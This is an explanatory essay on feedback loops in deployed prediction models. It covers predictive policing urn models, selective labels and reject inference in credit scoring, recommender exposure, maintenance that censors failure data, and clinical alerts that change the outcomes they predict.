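The precinct learns nothing that day about the district the officer didn't visit.

Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate. The share of black balls then settles at a random value that depends partly on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If it starts with hundreds of balls, the split stays close to the one in the old records, whether or not those records were accurate.

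Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would send the officer to B on 52.4% of days. They prove that under the urn model, the officer instead ends up going to B every day. When half the balls in the urn are black, 52.4% of new balls are black. At 60% black, the figure is 62.3%, and at 90%, it is 90.8%. The black share is always higher among new balls than in the urn, so the urn's black share keeps rising. Because B has more recorded crime, it gets more patrols, which then record more crime there.

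The proof describes the long run, which would take an extremely long time to reach with rates this close. On average, the number of black balls grows as the number of red balls to the power 1.1. For B's share of patrols to rise from half to 90%, the number of red balls would have to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Over any realistic period, luck and the old records affect the split of patrols far more than the one-point difference in crime does.

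Patrols concentrate in one area much faster when the difference in incident rates is larger and older data is discarded. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% a day, to imitate software that trains only on recent incidents. They used estimates for two areas of Oakland, California, of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

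Their correction adds a second draw. When the officer finds an offence, the precinct draws another ball and records the offence only if the ball has the other district's colour. If B gets 90% of the patrols, the precinct discards nine in ten of the offences it finds in B and only one in ten of those in A. If b is the share of black balls, which represent B, the chance of adding a black ball on a given day is b × 11% × (1 − b), and the chance of adding a red one is (1 − b) × 10% × b. Since b(1 − b) appears in both, new balls arrive in the ratio 11 to 10 whatever the urn contains, and B's share moves towards 52.4%.

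Throwing away records wastes data. Ensign and colleagues note that one could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to how often police visit its district, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Both methods require the officer to keep visiting both districts, because if b reaches 0 or 1, one district produces no new records to keep or weight.

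Residents also report crimes, and can do so when no officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both match the true rates, their formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols instead of the correct 52.4%, and gives the busier Oakland area 60% instead of 57%. These errors are small compared with sending every patrol to one place. But the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

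### From Oakland to Los Angeles

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They ran the algorithm published by PredPol's developers on Oakland police records of drug crime. PredPol is a commercial program used in Los Angeles and other US cities. According to Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac also used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread much more widely across the city.

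They then closed the loop by assuming that police had an additional 20% chance of discovering crime in the places the algorithm targeted. The predicted odds of crime in those places rose further above the odds elsewhere.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer a measure of it that doesn't come from the police. About 65% of the incidents were for possession, which made home addresses a reasonable guide to where drug crime occurs. Lum added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map of drug users being right. That is true, but only because the result follows from assuming that police find more crime where the algorithm sends them. The simulation doesn't show how large that effect is in a real city.

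Neither study observed a police department retraining a model on the results of its own patrols. The Markup (2021), an investigative technology news outlet, noted that the Oakland study involved no actual predictions and that few independent reviews of such software existed because the companies had not released their raw data. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, officers will find less of it in places they visit often, which counteracts the runaway feedback.

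The best field evidence here comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the trial's arrest records. On randomly chosen days, officers received a map of target areas from an algorithm that Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop, which used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. On the other days, they received a map from a police analyst. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analysts', but not more in proportion to the crime there.

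This is useful evidence about who gets arrested when a department starts using the software, but much weaker evidence about feedback. The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so any effect of the patrols on the crime records presumably fed into both sets of later maps. The doubled arrests also suggest a possible problem with using arrests as the label, because the model would have received twice as many from the places it had picked itself. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary crimes as its data.

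*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also used simulation, and found patrols in Baltimore less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

### What a lender never finds out

Suppose a lender trains its first model on years in which it lent mostly to salaried employees. The model gives self-employed applicants low scores, and the lender refuses them all, although 95% would have repaid. The next training set contains no self-employed borrowers, so it provides no evidence for raising their scores in the next version, and the lender refuses them again.

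This loop doesn't run away as the urn does. The urn counts offences, and the count rises with the number of visits. A lender typically estimates a rate, the share of loans that borrowers repay, and making more loans to a group doesn't raise its rate. If the precinct divided offences by patrols, it would find the 10% and 11% rates without a second draw, as long as the officer kept visiting both districts. Using a rate prevents the runaway, but a lender can't calculate one for a group that gets no loans.

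*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a rare dataset from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans to people it would usually have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the normal way, so Monedo's scoring clearly worked. But Monedo normally accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants. Together, these figures imply that between 16% and 27% of the people it refused would have repaid, and its ordinary loan records could not have revealed any of them.

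The loop can persist even when the model is almost perfectly accurate on the cases in its training data, as an example from Valdrighi and colleagues shows. Everyone in a population would repay a loan. A tenth of the people have the feature value x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model has one parameter, θ, which can't be negative, and estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender grants a loan if this is at least 50%, so for any θ above zero, only the small group gets loans. They all repay, and a larger θ fits that result better, so retraining pushes θ up to the highest value allowed. At θ = 5, the model estimates a 99.3% chance of repayment for the borrowers and 0.7% for everybody else. It is badly wrong about 90% of the population, although nobody has reacted to the model.

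In this crude model, good news about one group automatically counts against the other. A model with a separate parameter for each group would avoid that, but it would also learn nothing about the refused group, so it would keep any low estimate it started with. The lender's repayment records would look the same if the refused people really were bad risks.

### Which mistakes correct themselves

Lending loops correct bad approvals because the borrower defaults, the default enters the data, and the next version of the model is less likely to approve similar applicants. A bad refusal also costs the lender money in lost profit, but the lender never finds out that the applicant would have repaid.

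To see how this asymmetry adds up, suppose a lender makes 100 short loans per quarter to each of many groups of applicants, and drops any group in which fewer than 85 borrowers repay. A bad group, with a true repayment rate of 80%, has a 13% chance of passing one quarter and less than a 2% chance of passing two, so the lender soon stops lending to most bad groups. A good group, with a true rate of 90%, has only a 4% chance of failing in any quarter, but once it fails it gets no more loans and can't show that it would repay. After three years, 39% of the good groups have lost access to credit through bad luck. A lender that pooled all its past data would make fewer of these errors, but would be no more able to discover them.

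Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining, with new applicants from the same population each time. The model trained only on accepted applicants improved as its data grew, but it never performed as well as a model also trained on how the refused applicants would have behaved. On average, the share of bad loans among those the first model accepted was about six percentage points higher. The loop corrected itself only in part, even though the unchanging population made conditions favourable in at least one respect.

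The argument also depends on one kind of mistake being visible, and in the urn model neither kind is. An officer who goes to B far too often still finds offences there, and each one seems to justify going back.

### Guessing the missing labels

Lenders have tried for decades to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The simplest method counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another uses the existing model to label them. In "parcelling", the lender sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than among accepted applicants with similar scores. Reweighting gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, so the lender doesn't have to guess individual labels, but it can't represent kinds of applicants the lender has never accepted. *Learning under selective labels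 in the presence of expert consistency* argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

A bank sees repayment only on the loans it accepts, which can leave the default rate among all applicants very uncertain. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would be 1.7% if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 61% if all of them would have. Every rate in between is compatible with the same 4,000 repayment records, so no test on those records can identify the right one. Reject inference produces a single rate by adding an assumption, and the paper concludes that the bank's data do not identify what the method is supposed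 to correct for.

The assumptions come in two main kinds. Statisticians call labels "missing at random" if refusal is unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same recorded features. Labels are "missing not at random" if refusal is still related to repayment among those applicants. For example, a loan officer may turn down an applicant because of a court judgment that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same problem for judges, who may know things about a defendant that an algorithm doesn't.

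A lender is likely to have trouble with one assumption or the other. If it follows its score strictly, it can defend the first assumption, but it has no borrowers below the threshold and must extrapolate from those above it. If its officers sometimes overrule the score, it has some low-scoring borrowers, but the officers probably chose them for reasons missing from the data. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when labels are missing not at random, which it describes as the most relevant case, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

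Kozodoi and colleagues could test it, because they had Monedo's random loans. They measured the share of bad loans that each model would accept if it approved the best 20% to 40% of applicants:

| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit-bureau score | 25.1% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
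| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Label only a carefully selected few | 22.1% |

The last method is the researchers' own, and even they call the potential of reject inference modest. Several of the other methods did worse than ignoring the problem. These results fit the wider disagreement that *Reject Inference* (2025) describes, in which some researchers attribute any benefit to chance and others expect moderate gains. Repeated retraining by lenders may add a further risk. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that reject inference can then raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases a model catches, collapses.

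Fraud teams face the same problem with blocked payments. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model to write a scoring rule for training a system on both approved and blocked payments. Over four months of later data, the system's precision, weighted by dollar value, was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than that of a system trained only on approved payments. The paper cautions against treating the labels inferred for blocked payments as the truth. The method can pass on an old system's bias if that system blocked payments because of features that newer models don't use.

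Valdrighi and colleagues put limits on the probability of repayment instead of guessing each missing label, then train the model against the worst case within those limits. The limits come from assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, so a refused applicant who closely resembles several borrowers gets a narrow range. In a lending simulation, this method came closer than the alternatives to a model trained on all the labels. Reusing data from earlier versions of the model, without such limits, hardly helped. But someone has to decide how quickly the chance of repaying can change from one applicant to the next, and under a strict threshold this can't be estimated from the accepted loans either. The researchers suggest estimating it from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

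### Clicks on what people were shown

Showing an item on a recommendation platform is like granting a loan, and both kinds of loop can occur. Suppose a music service fills the one slot on its front page by drawing songs in proportion to their past clicks. This process works like the urn, because songs that happen to do well early are shown more often and so get more clicks.

If the service instead ranks songs by clicks per showing, extra showings no longer inflate a song's score, but the ranking can stop changing. Suppose the current song has a measured click rate of 5%, and the model predicts 3% for a new song that 8% of listeners would click on. The service never shows the new song, so it never gets the data to correct that prediction, while its estimate for the one song it shows stays accurate. The problem is larger than in lending because a front page has room for only a tiny part of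 the catalogue, so most items get no labels even if the model doesn't score them poorly. It gets worse if the service records unshown items as "not clicked", which can create false labels just as recording unopened pumps as "no crack" can.

The data alone don't easily separate the effects of exposure from a real change in taste. As Pagan and colleagues point out, the time a user spends on some content depends on what the system suggested, whether or not the user's interests have changed.

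*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles and explains why good field evidence is hard to get. Simulations are easy to repeat but rest on strong assumptions. Most records of real behaviour belong to large companies that are reluctant to share them, and the records alone rarely establish what caused what. Experiments that give different recommendations to different users can establish causes, but the choices of one group still affect people in the control group. Platforms run such experiments all the time, but outside researchers seldom see the results.

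Exposure loops can also distort tests that compare recommenders. If a platform tests two recommenders side by side and trains both on all users' clicks, each learns from clicks on items that only the other showed. The test can then make both look better at discovering new items than either would be alone.

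## Maintenance that prevents the failures a model needs to learn from

An overhauled pump still gets a label, unlike a rejected loan applicant, but the label describes the pump after the overhaul. Nobody can observe how long it would have run without the overhaul.

This is a form of censoring, which means knowing only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, describes it with two times for each machine. W₁ is the age at which the machine would fail without preventive maintenance. W₂ is the age at which the crew would service it if it had not failed first. The log contains only the smaller of the two, and which one it was. If the crew overhauls a pump at 14 months, W₂ is 14, and we know only that W₁ is more than 14.

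With enough records of this kind, a company can estimate how often pumps of a given age fail under its present maintenance. But in general it cannot recover the distribution of W₁, which it needs to decide how much maintenance is worth paying for, because many different combinations of W₁ and W₂ produce the same log. Statisticians call this the Cox–Tsiatis impasse.

The usual solution is to assume that W₁ and W₂ are independent, which lets the data determine the distribution of W₁. Lindqvist considers this unreasonable for maintenance, because the crew probably knows something about the machine's condition and acts on it before the failure. A good alarm makes the dependence stronger, since the crew tends to arrive shortly before the pump would have failed. An alarm that picked pumps at random would leave the two times independent and distort the data much less.

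### A thousand pumps

Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, of which 100 would fail in the next 30 days. The model flags the 200 pumps with high vibration, including 80 of those 100. Technicians overhaul all 200 on the first day, and every overhaul works. By the end of the month the log shows 20 failures, none of them among the flagged pumps.

Without maintenance, the flagged pumps had a 40% risk of failure and the others 2.5%. What the next model learns depends on how the script enters the overhauled pumps:

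| Entry for the 200 overhauled pumps | Risk at high vibration | Risk for the other pumps | Risk for the whole fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True risk without maintenance | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Healthy | 0% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Dropped from the data | No data | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Independently censored | No data | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Failed | 100% | 2.5% | 22% |

If the script labels them healthy, the next version of the model ranks the high-vibration pumps as the safest in the fleet. Suppose the company has a similar thousand pumps the following month and the planner again assigns 200 overhauls. They all go to low-vibration pumps, where they prevent about five of the 20 failures, while the 80 high-vibration pumps that overhauls would have saved break down. The company has about 95 failures instead of 20, only about five fewer than with no maintenance.

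Those breakdowns correct the ranking. If the engineers train only on the latest month, the versions alternate, as in the example from Perdomo and colleagues. If they pool all their data, the third version estimates a risk of 20% at high vibration, and the technicians return to those pumps. But each successful month adds 200 more "healthy" rows. After 17 months the estimate has fallen to 2.4%, just below the figure for the other pumps, and in the eighteenth month the company makes the same mistake again.

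In this example, the ranking reverses only if the planner acts on more than about 94% of the alarms. Suppose the technicians reach only 160 of the 200 flagged pumps and skip the rest without regard to their condition. Of the 40 they skip, 16 fail, so the recorded failure rate at high vibration is 8%. This is a fifth of the true risk but still far above 2.5%, so the ranking does not change. Overhauls that sometimes fail to fix the fault would also let some failures into the data. Underestimated risk therefore seems a much more common danger than a reversed ranking.

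Dropping the overhauled pumps avoids the false labels but leaves the model with no high-vibration pumps to learn from, much as the lender had no refused applicants to learn from. A model built from decision trees would typically treat a high-vibration pump like the most similar pumps it has seen and give it a risk of around 2.5%, a sixteenth of the true risk. A linear model might do better if vibration also helps predict failure among the other 800 pumps.

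Independent censoring treats each overhauled pump as one that ran without failing until its overhaul and then left the study. It assumes that the pump would then have failed at the same rate as the pumps that stayed. Since all 200 left on the first day, the estimate for the fleet is 2.5%, the same as if the engineers had dropped them from the data. If the technicians had come on the tenth day, before any of these pumps failed, the data would include 2,000 pump-days at high vibration with no failures. A survival model that used vibration as a feature could then rank these pumps as the safest, like the model with the false labels.

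The failure rate without maintenance could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 200 overhauled pumps would have failed, to 22%, if all of them would have. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal the true rate, just as it would not for the German bank's refused applicants.

### Assumptions about the crew

To get further, the company has to assume something about how its crew decides. Roger Cooke proposed an assumption called random signs censoring. In Lindqvist's explanation, a machine gives some signal before it fails, and the crew either discovers the signal or misses it. The assumption is that the chance of discovery doesn't depend on the age at which the machine would fail. Formally, the event W₂ < W₁ is independent of W₁. The failures that still happen are then a random sample of all those that would have happened without maintenance, so the company can estimate the distribution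 of W₁ directly from their ages.

For example, suppose half of a company's pumps would fail at 10 months and half at 20. The crew foresees 80% of these failures and overhauls those pumps a month before they would fail. For every 100 pumps, the log contains 40 overhauls at 9 months, 10 failures at 10 months, 40 overhauls at 19 months and 10 failures at 20 months. The 20 logged failures split evenly between the two ages, which matches the true pattern. However, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that assumes independent censoring, divides the number of failures at each age by the number of pumps still running. At 10 months, 10 of the 60 remaining pumps fail, so the method estimates that 17% of pumps fail by that age, when the true figure is 50%.

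Random signs censoring also gives wrong answers if the crew is better at foreseeing some failures than others. Suppose 50 pumps would fail early and 50 late, and the crew foresees 60% of the early failures and 90% of the late ones. The log then has 20 early failures and 5 late ones, so the method's estimate is that 80% of pumps fail early. A similar error seems likely with a vibration alarm, because a worn bearing may vibrate for weeks while a seal can crack without warning, and the mix of these faults may change with a pump's age.

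Even where the assumption holds, it only lets us estimate lifetimes across the whole fleet, not the risk for each kind of pump. In the thousand-pump example, all 20 pumps that failed had low vibration, so they provide no evidence that high vibration is dangerous. Applying the assumption separately to the high-vibration pumps doesn't help, because none of them failed and there is no sample of failures to use.

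The repair alert model of Lindqvist, Støve and Langseth is a special case of random signs censoring that also describes when the crew acts. It uses a function G, which is zero at age zero and increases with age. If a pump would fail at age x and the crew forestalls the failure with an overhaul, the chance that the overhaul comes by age z is G(z)/G(x). With G(z) = z, the overhaul is equally likely at any age before the failure, so for a pump that would fail at 12 months, it has a 25% chance of falling in the last three months. With G(z) = z², the chance is 44%, because the crew becomes more alert as the pump ages. A G that grows exponentially roughly describes a sensor alarm with the same average warning time at every age.

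The extra assumption lets the company estimate the crew's habits along with the lifetimes. That assumption can fail even if random signs censoring holds, for instance if the crew does most of its overhauls during a factory's summer shutdown, which comes at a different age for each pump. The model also still relies on random signs censoring, so it doesn't help with a crew that foresees some kinds of failure better than others.

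A company could also model the inspections. *An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013) describes a machine that first becomes damaged and later fails. Inspections come at random intervals with a known distribution, and the crew repairs the machine at the first inspection after the damage, or at failure if that comes sooner. Suppose damaged pumps last another 60 days on average, with a constant daily risk of failure, and the crew inspects every 30 days. If damage starts at a random point between inspections, about 21% of damaged pumps fail before the crew finds them. A company that observed the 21% could calculate the 60-day average from it. But this requires inspection dates that don't depend on the pump's condition, and a company doesn't meet that requirement if it inspects whichever pumps its model scores highest.

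Lindqvist also mentions a result by Zheng and Klein that makes it possible to recover both distributions if the form and strength of the dependence between W₁ and W₂ are already known. Neither can be learned from the log, but an engineer could still try several strengths and see how much the estimates change.

### "Survival models already handle censoring"

Many engineers would reply that survival analysis is designed for unfinished records. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026) make this case for predictive maintenance in *SurvCF(t)*. They note that failures are rare and that many records end while the machine is still running. Discarding these records, or treating them as failures, wastes data and biases the estimates. Their model divides the future into short steps and estimates the risk of failure in each. If a machine fails, training increases the probability the model assigns to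 survival up to that step and failure in it. If the record ends without a failure, training increases only the probability of survival up to that point.

As Amram, Dunn and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Predictive Maintenance for Hard Drives*, a machine that has run for 90 days without failing had at least 90 days of life left on the first day. This is true whether the record ended because the study finished or because a technician intervened. But the model must also estimate what would have happened after day 90, and it does so from the machines that kept running. That estimate is reliable only if the machines whose records ended were no closer to failure than comparable machines that kept running.

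This condition holds when a study ends on a fixed date, when a company sells a site for reasons unrelated to its machines, or when the crew services every pump after the same number of running hours. It can also hold when an alarm triggers the service, if the model's features include everything that influenced the decision. Two pumps with the same features then have the same risk, regardless of which one the technician services. But the model can learn that risk only if some pumps with those features keep running without an overhaul, and a planner who overhauls every flagged pump leaves none. If the planner sometimes makes exceptions, the reasons for them may not be in the data, as when loan officers overrule a credit score.

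Karazian and colleagues assume ordinary censoring and do not model any dependence on maintenance. Two of their three test sets consist of simulated aircraft engines, whose records they cut off at a fixed number of cycles. This cutoff does not depend on the engine's condition, so these tests cannot show what happens when an alarm ends the record. The method also suggests changes in operation that would lengthen a machine's predicted life, and any bias in the survival model would carry over into that advice.

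In *System-Level Predictive Maintenance*, Miller and Dubrawski (2019) accept treating maintenance as censoring when the crew replaces a single component near failure with one that is as good as new. This is reasonable for the new component, which starts a fresh record, but it seems too generous for the old one, because replacing components near failure ends the records that were about to contain a failure.

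### What surveys and public data leave out

Miller and Dubrawski recognised that failures may be rare or absent in training data "as a direct result of maintenance", and wrote that developers need to account for its effects. Reliability statisticians had already spent years studying how maintenance affects failure data. More recent work on machine learning for maintenance does not always address the problem.

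Jamshidi, Kim and Arif (2025), in *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods*, name two main obstacles in the data: failures are much rarer than non-failures, and there are often too many features. They do not discuss maintenance as a reason why failures are missing. One recommended treatment for rare failures is to give them more weight, and the survey cites Battifarano and colleagues (2018), who weighted them 100 to 1. But weighting cannot supply the failures that maintenance prevented. In the thousand-pump example, this would count each of the 20 recorded failures 100 times, but the high-vibration pumps would still have none.

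*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on 10,000 synthetic machines, of which 3.3% fail. "Causal" here refers to the physical mechanisms behind a failure, such as overheating. The features include no maintenance actions, so the benchmark can't test whether a model has learned what maintenance does. Its cost calculation assumes that a correct alarm leads to a $5,000 repair that prevents the downtime, while a missed failure costs $25,000. A factory that made those repairs would remove those failures from its next training set. If a model caught 60 of the 66 failures in the benchmark's test set and the machines were repaired, the next model would have only six failures to learn from.

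The data sets that researchers share contain few real failures that anyone can take at face value:

| Data set | Machines | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetroPT | One air compressor on a metro train in Porto, January to June 2022 | Three faults from the operator's maintenance reports |
| Backblaze | About 130,000 hard drives in use in 2020 | Removal from service, with 7,033 cases from 2013 to early 2020 |
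| Scania Component X | More than 33,000 trucks | A repair during the study |
| C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS | Simulated aircraft engines | The end of the simulated engine's life |
| Synthetic machine tools used by Dhande and colleagues | 10,000 | Rules in the simulation, one of which counts either replacement or failure of a tool |

The MetroPT dataset, described in *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Gama and colleagues, 2022), contains nearly 11 million readings collected over six months but covers only two air leaks and one oil leak. A model can learn normal operation from these readings, but three failures are far too few to estimate how the risk of failure varies with the readings, or to detect that maintenance has prevented a fourth.

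At Backblaze, a data storage company, the error goes the other way. Amram and colleagues report that the company labels a drive as failed whenever staff remove it. Some of these drives have stopped working, but others still run and are removed because they have started to report errors that they cannot correct. This matches the last row of the table for the thousand pumps, where the data confirm every alarm. A model trained on such labels partly learns the company's removal rule, and one of the survival trees that Amram and colleagues fitted uses the error count. They also cite evidence that these errors help predict failure. In a study of Google's drives, those with a first error of this kind were 39 times as likely to fail within 60 days as those without. But no one can tell from the labels alone how many of the removed drives would have kept working. The Scania label has the same problem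 if any of the repairs were precautionary.

None of these works follows a deployed maintenance model through retraining and measures whether it got worse because earlier alarms had prevented failures. The case for this loop in industry therefore rests on statistical theory, worked examples and known labelling practices. A decline in the model's performance would be hard to recognise among the other changes at a plant, especially since the first effect of the alarms is the fall in failures that managers paid for. Ordinary practice may still protect many companies, because failures enter the data when planners ignore some alarms, crews run short of time or overhauls don't work.

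### Estimating the effect of maintenance

The labels cause trouble because the model predicts a single risk for each pump, when the risk with an overhaul differs from the risk without one. A model could estimate both if its data recorded what the crew did. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Prescriptive Maintenance with Causal Machine Learning*, try this on more than 4,000 full-service contracts from an equipment manufacturer. Under such a contract, the manufacturer maintains a customer's machine for a fixed price and must choose in advance how often to service it. More frequent service costs more but should reduce failures and unplanned major repairs.

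Each past contract records what happened at only one service frequency, not the counterfactual outcomes, which are what would have happened at other frequencies. The manufacturer also tended to service some kinds of machine more than others, so a simple comparison of frequent with infrequent servicing would compare different kinds of machine. The method first trains a neural network to generate plausible outcomes for the frequencies that a machine did not receive. It then trains a second network on the real and generated outcomes, and uses that network's predictions and the costs to set the schedule.

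Since nobody knows the true counterfactual outcomes, the researchers made the test semi-synthetic. They kept the real machines and contracts but calculated the numbers of failures and major repairs from a formula, in which servicing helps some machines more than others. The three approaches they compared had these results, averaged over five runs:

| Approach | Cost above the ideal schedule |
| --- | --- |
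| Causal method, separate schedule for each machine | 7% |
| Ordinary neural network, separate schedule for each machine | 11% |
| Causal method, same schedule for every machine | 24% |

Correcting for past maintenance decisions saved about four percentage points, while separate schedules saved far more. In a further test, the researchers varied how strongly past servicing depended on the machine. The ordinary network predicted well when the simulation assigned servicing at random and worse as that dependence grew, while the causal method performed about equally well throughout. This is evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but the simulation guaranteed one of the most important assumptions, because its formula made outcomes depend only on characteristics in the data and on random noise.

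The later journal version gives examples of how the assumptions fail in practice (Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues, *Optimizing the preventive maintenance frequency with causal machine learning*). Customers may skip services that the manufacturer prescribed. The records may omit a machine's site, even though machines at some sites were serviced more for reasons connected with their condition. Or every machine over five years old may have had at least ten services per period, so there is no evidence about old machines with fewer. The last example is the most serious for a company with an alarm. If the planner overhauls all flagged pumps, no causal method can estimate from the log what happens to a flagged pump left alone. Servicing machines at random would supply the evidence, but the paper warns that some might then get too little maintenance, which would be unethical for equipment such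 as hospital life support.

*Failure prediction vs. maintenance prescription*, a companion study by Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues, used the outcomes the manufacturer actually recorded. It classified each contract as having many or few failures and much or little maintenance. It then ranked machines using four models that predicted the risk of failure and four counterparts that predicted the benefit of maintenance. The risk models predicted failure moderately well, but all four did worse than a random ranking on the study's measure of prevented failures. Three of the benefit models did better than both their risk-based counterparts and a random ranking, and the fourth did slightly worse than random.

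One explanation is that a routine service comes too late for a machine that is about to fail, while a healthier machine might still benefit from cleaning or fresh oil. The study acknowledges that it did not correct for the manufacturer's past choices. If the manufacturer gave more maintenance to machines it knew were troublesome, maintenance would look less effective than it was, perhaps especially among the machines with the highest predicted risk. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that predicting failures well is enough to prevent them, but not a reliable estimate of how many failures either ranking would prevent. According to the study, public maintenance data sets typically contain no record of interventions, so other researchers can't easily repeat the comparison.

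### Opened pumps, test rigs and simulations

A technician who overhauls a pump can often see how worn it was. This is the most direct evidence about W₁ that a company can get without letting the pump fail. Suppose the technicians in the thousand-pump example strip down all 200 flagged pumps and grade the bearings. They find severe wear in 75 of the 80 pumps that would have failed and in 15 of the other 120. If the script counts severe wear as a failure, the next model learns a risk of 45% at high vibration, which is much closer than zero to the true risk of 40%.

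The technician's grade is still a judgment about whether the pump would have failed. The company has to establish how often severe wear leads to failure within 30 days, and some faults, such as those in control electronics, may leave no visible damage. A technician who knows that the model raised an alarm may also look harder for damage or be quicker to call it severe. Hiding the score until the technician has graded the part would reduce this bias. The company gets grades only for the pumps it opens, so the teardown findings are also selective labels. It would be safest to store the outcome, the crew's action and the finding in separate columns, so that engineers can later change how they label a worn bearing.

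Engineers can test some parts on a rig after removing them. A storage company, for example, could keep a few withdrawn drives running without customers' data and see how long they last. More commonly, engineers run new components without maintenance until they break. Miller and Dubrawski list several public data sets of bearings and cutting tools that researchers use for predicting remaining life. They add that such experiments are usually too expensive or impractical for whole systems of interacting parts. Loads also vary much more in the field than on a rig, so a model trained on rig data may misjudge a pump that starts and stops all day.

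The company's alarms can change field data but not rig data, which correspond to the outside data in Lee and Zrnic's analysis. Suppose that every month the company labels its 200 overhauled pumps healthy but also adds data from 20 high-vibration rig pumps, eight of which fail within 30 days. The estimated risk at high vibration is then 3.6%. This is far too low, but it stays above the 2.5% for other pumps however long the loop runs, so the ranking never reverses. Giving the rig pumps more weight would bring the estimate closer to 40%, provided they fail at the same rate as pumps in the field.

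Physics simulations can supply examples of failure more cheaply. C-MAPSS simulates engines running from a healthy state to failure, and the newer N-CMAPSS dataset uses flight conditions recorded on real commercial flights. However, a simulation covers only the kinds of failure its designers included, and Miller and Dubrawski point out that building one for an existing complex machine can be prohibitively expensive. They also describe a proposal to use sensor readings and maintenance records to narrow down a machine's present state, then project its wear forward with a physical model. For an overhauled pump, such a projection could estimate the failure that the crew prevented, and teardown findings would provide a check on the estimated wear.

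## Medical alerts that change the outcomes they predict

A computer on a hospital ward warns that a patient is likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. A nurse gives fluids and antibiotics early, and the patient recovers. The hospital's database records "no shock". This is an altered outcome because the label is correct but describes a patient who got treatment because of the alert.

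The ward patient's record looks normal even when the alert has changed the outcome, because it contains both the features from before the alert and an outcome from after it. By contrast, a refused loan applicant has no label, and a censored machine's record stops before the failure. The pump company also recorded altered outcomes when its script entered overhauled pumps as healthy. But an overhaul often removes a fault entirely, while a medical treatment usually only lowers the risk, by an amount that varies between patients.

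### Victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argued that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They added that refitting may not be the best response. Suppose, for example, that a model correctly predicts that a group of ward patients has a 40% risk of shock without early treatment.

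1. Clinicians heed the alert and treat 80% of the group early.
2. The treatment works. It halves the risk, so 24% of the group go into shock.
3. The training data do not separate treated from untreated patients, so the group appears to have a risk of 24%.
4. The engineers refit the model, and the new version predicts 24%.

The first two premises are enough to make the old version look wrong, because it predicted that 40% of the group would go into shock and only 24% did. The other two make the new version actually wrong, because it predicts 24%, which is the risk for patients whose doctors have just seen a prediction of 40%. If the hospital treats early only when the predicted risk is above 30%, nobody in the group gets early treatment under the new version, and 40% go into shock.

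In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse what happens when a hospital repeatedly retrains a risk score. They assume that clinicians intervene more when the score is higher and that each version trains only on the latest data. Successive predictions then overshoot in alternate directions, and eventually either settle on one value or switch between two.

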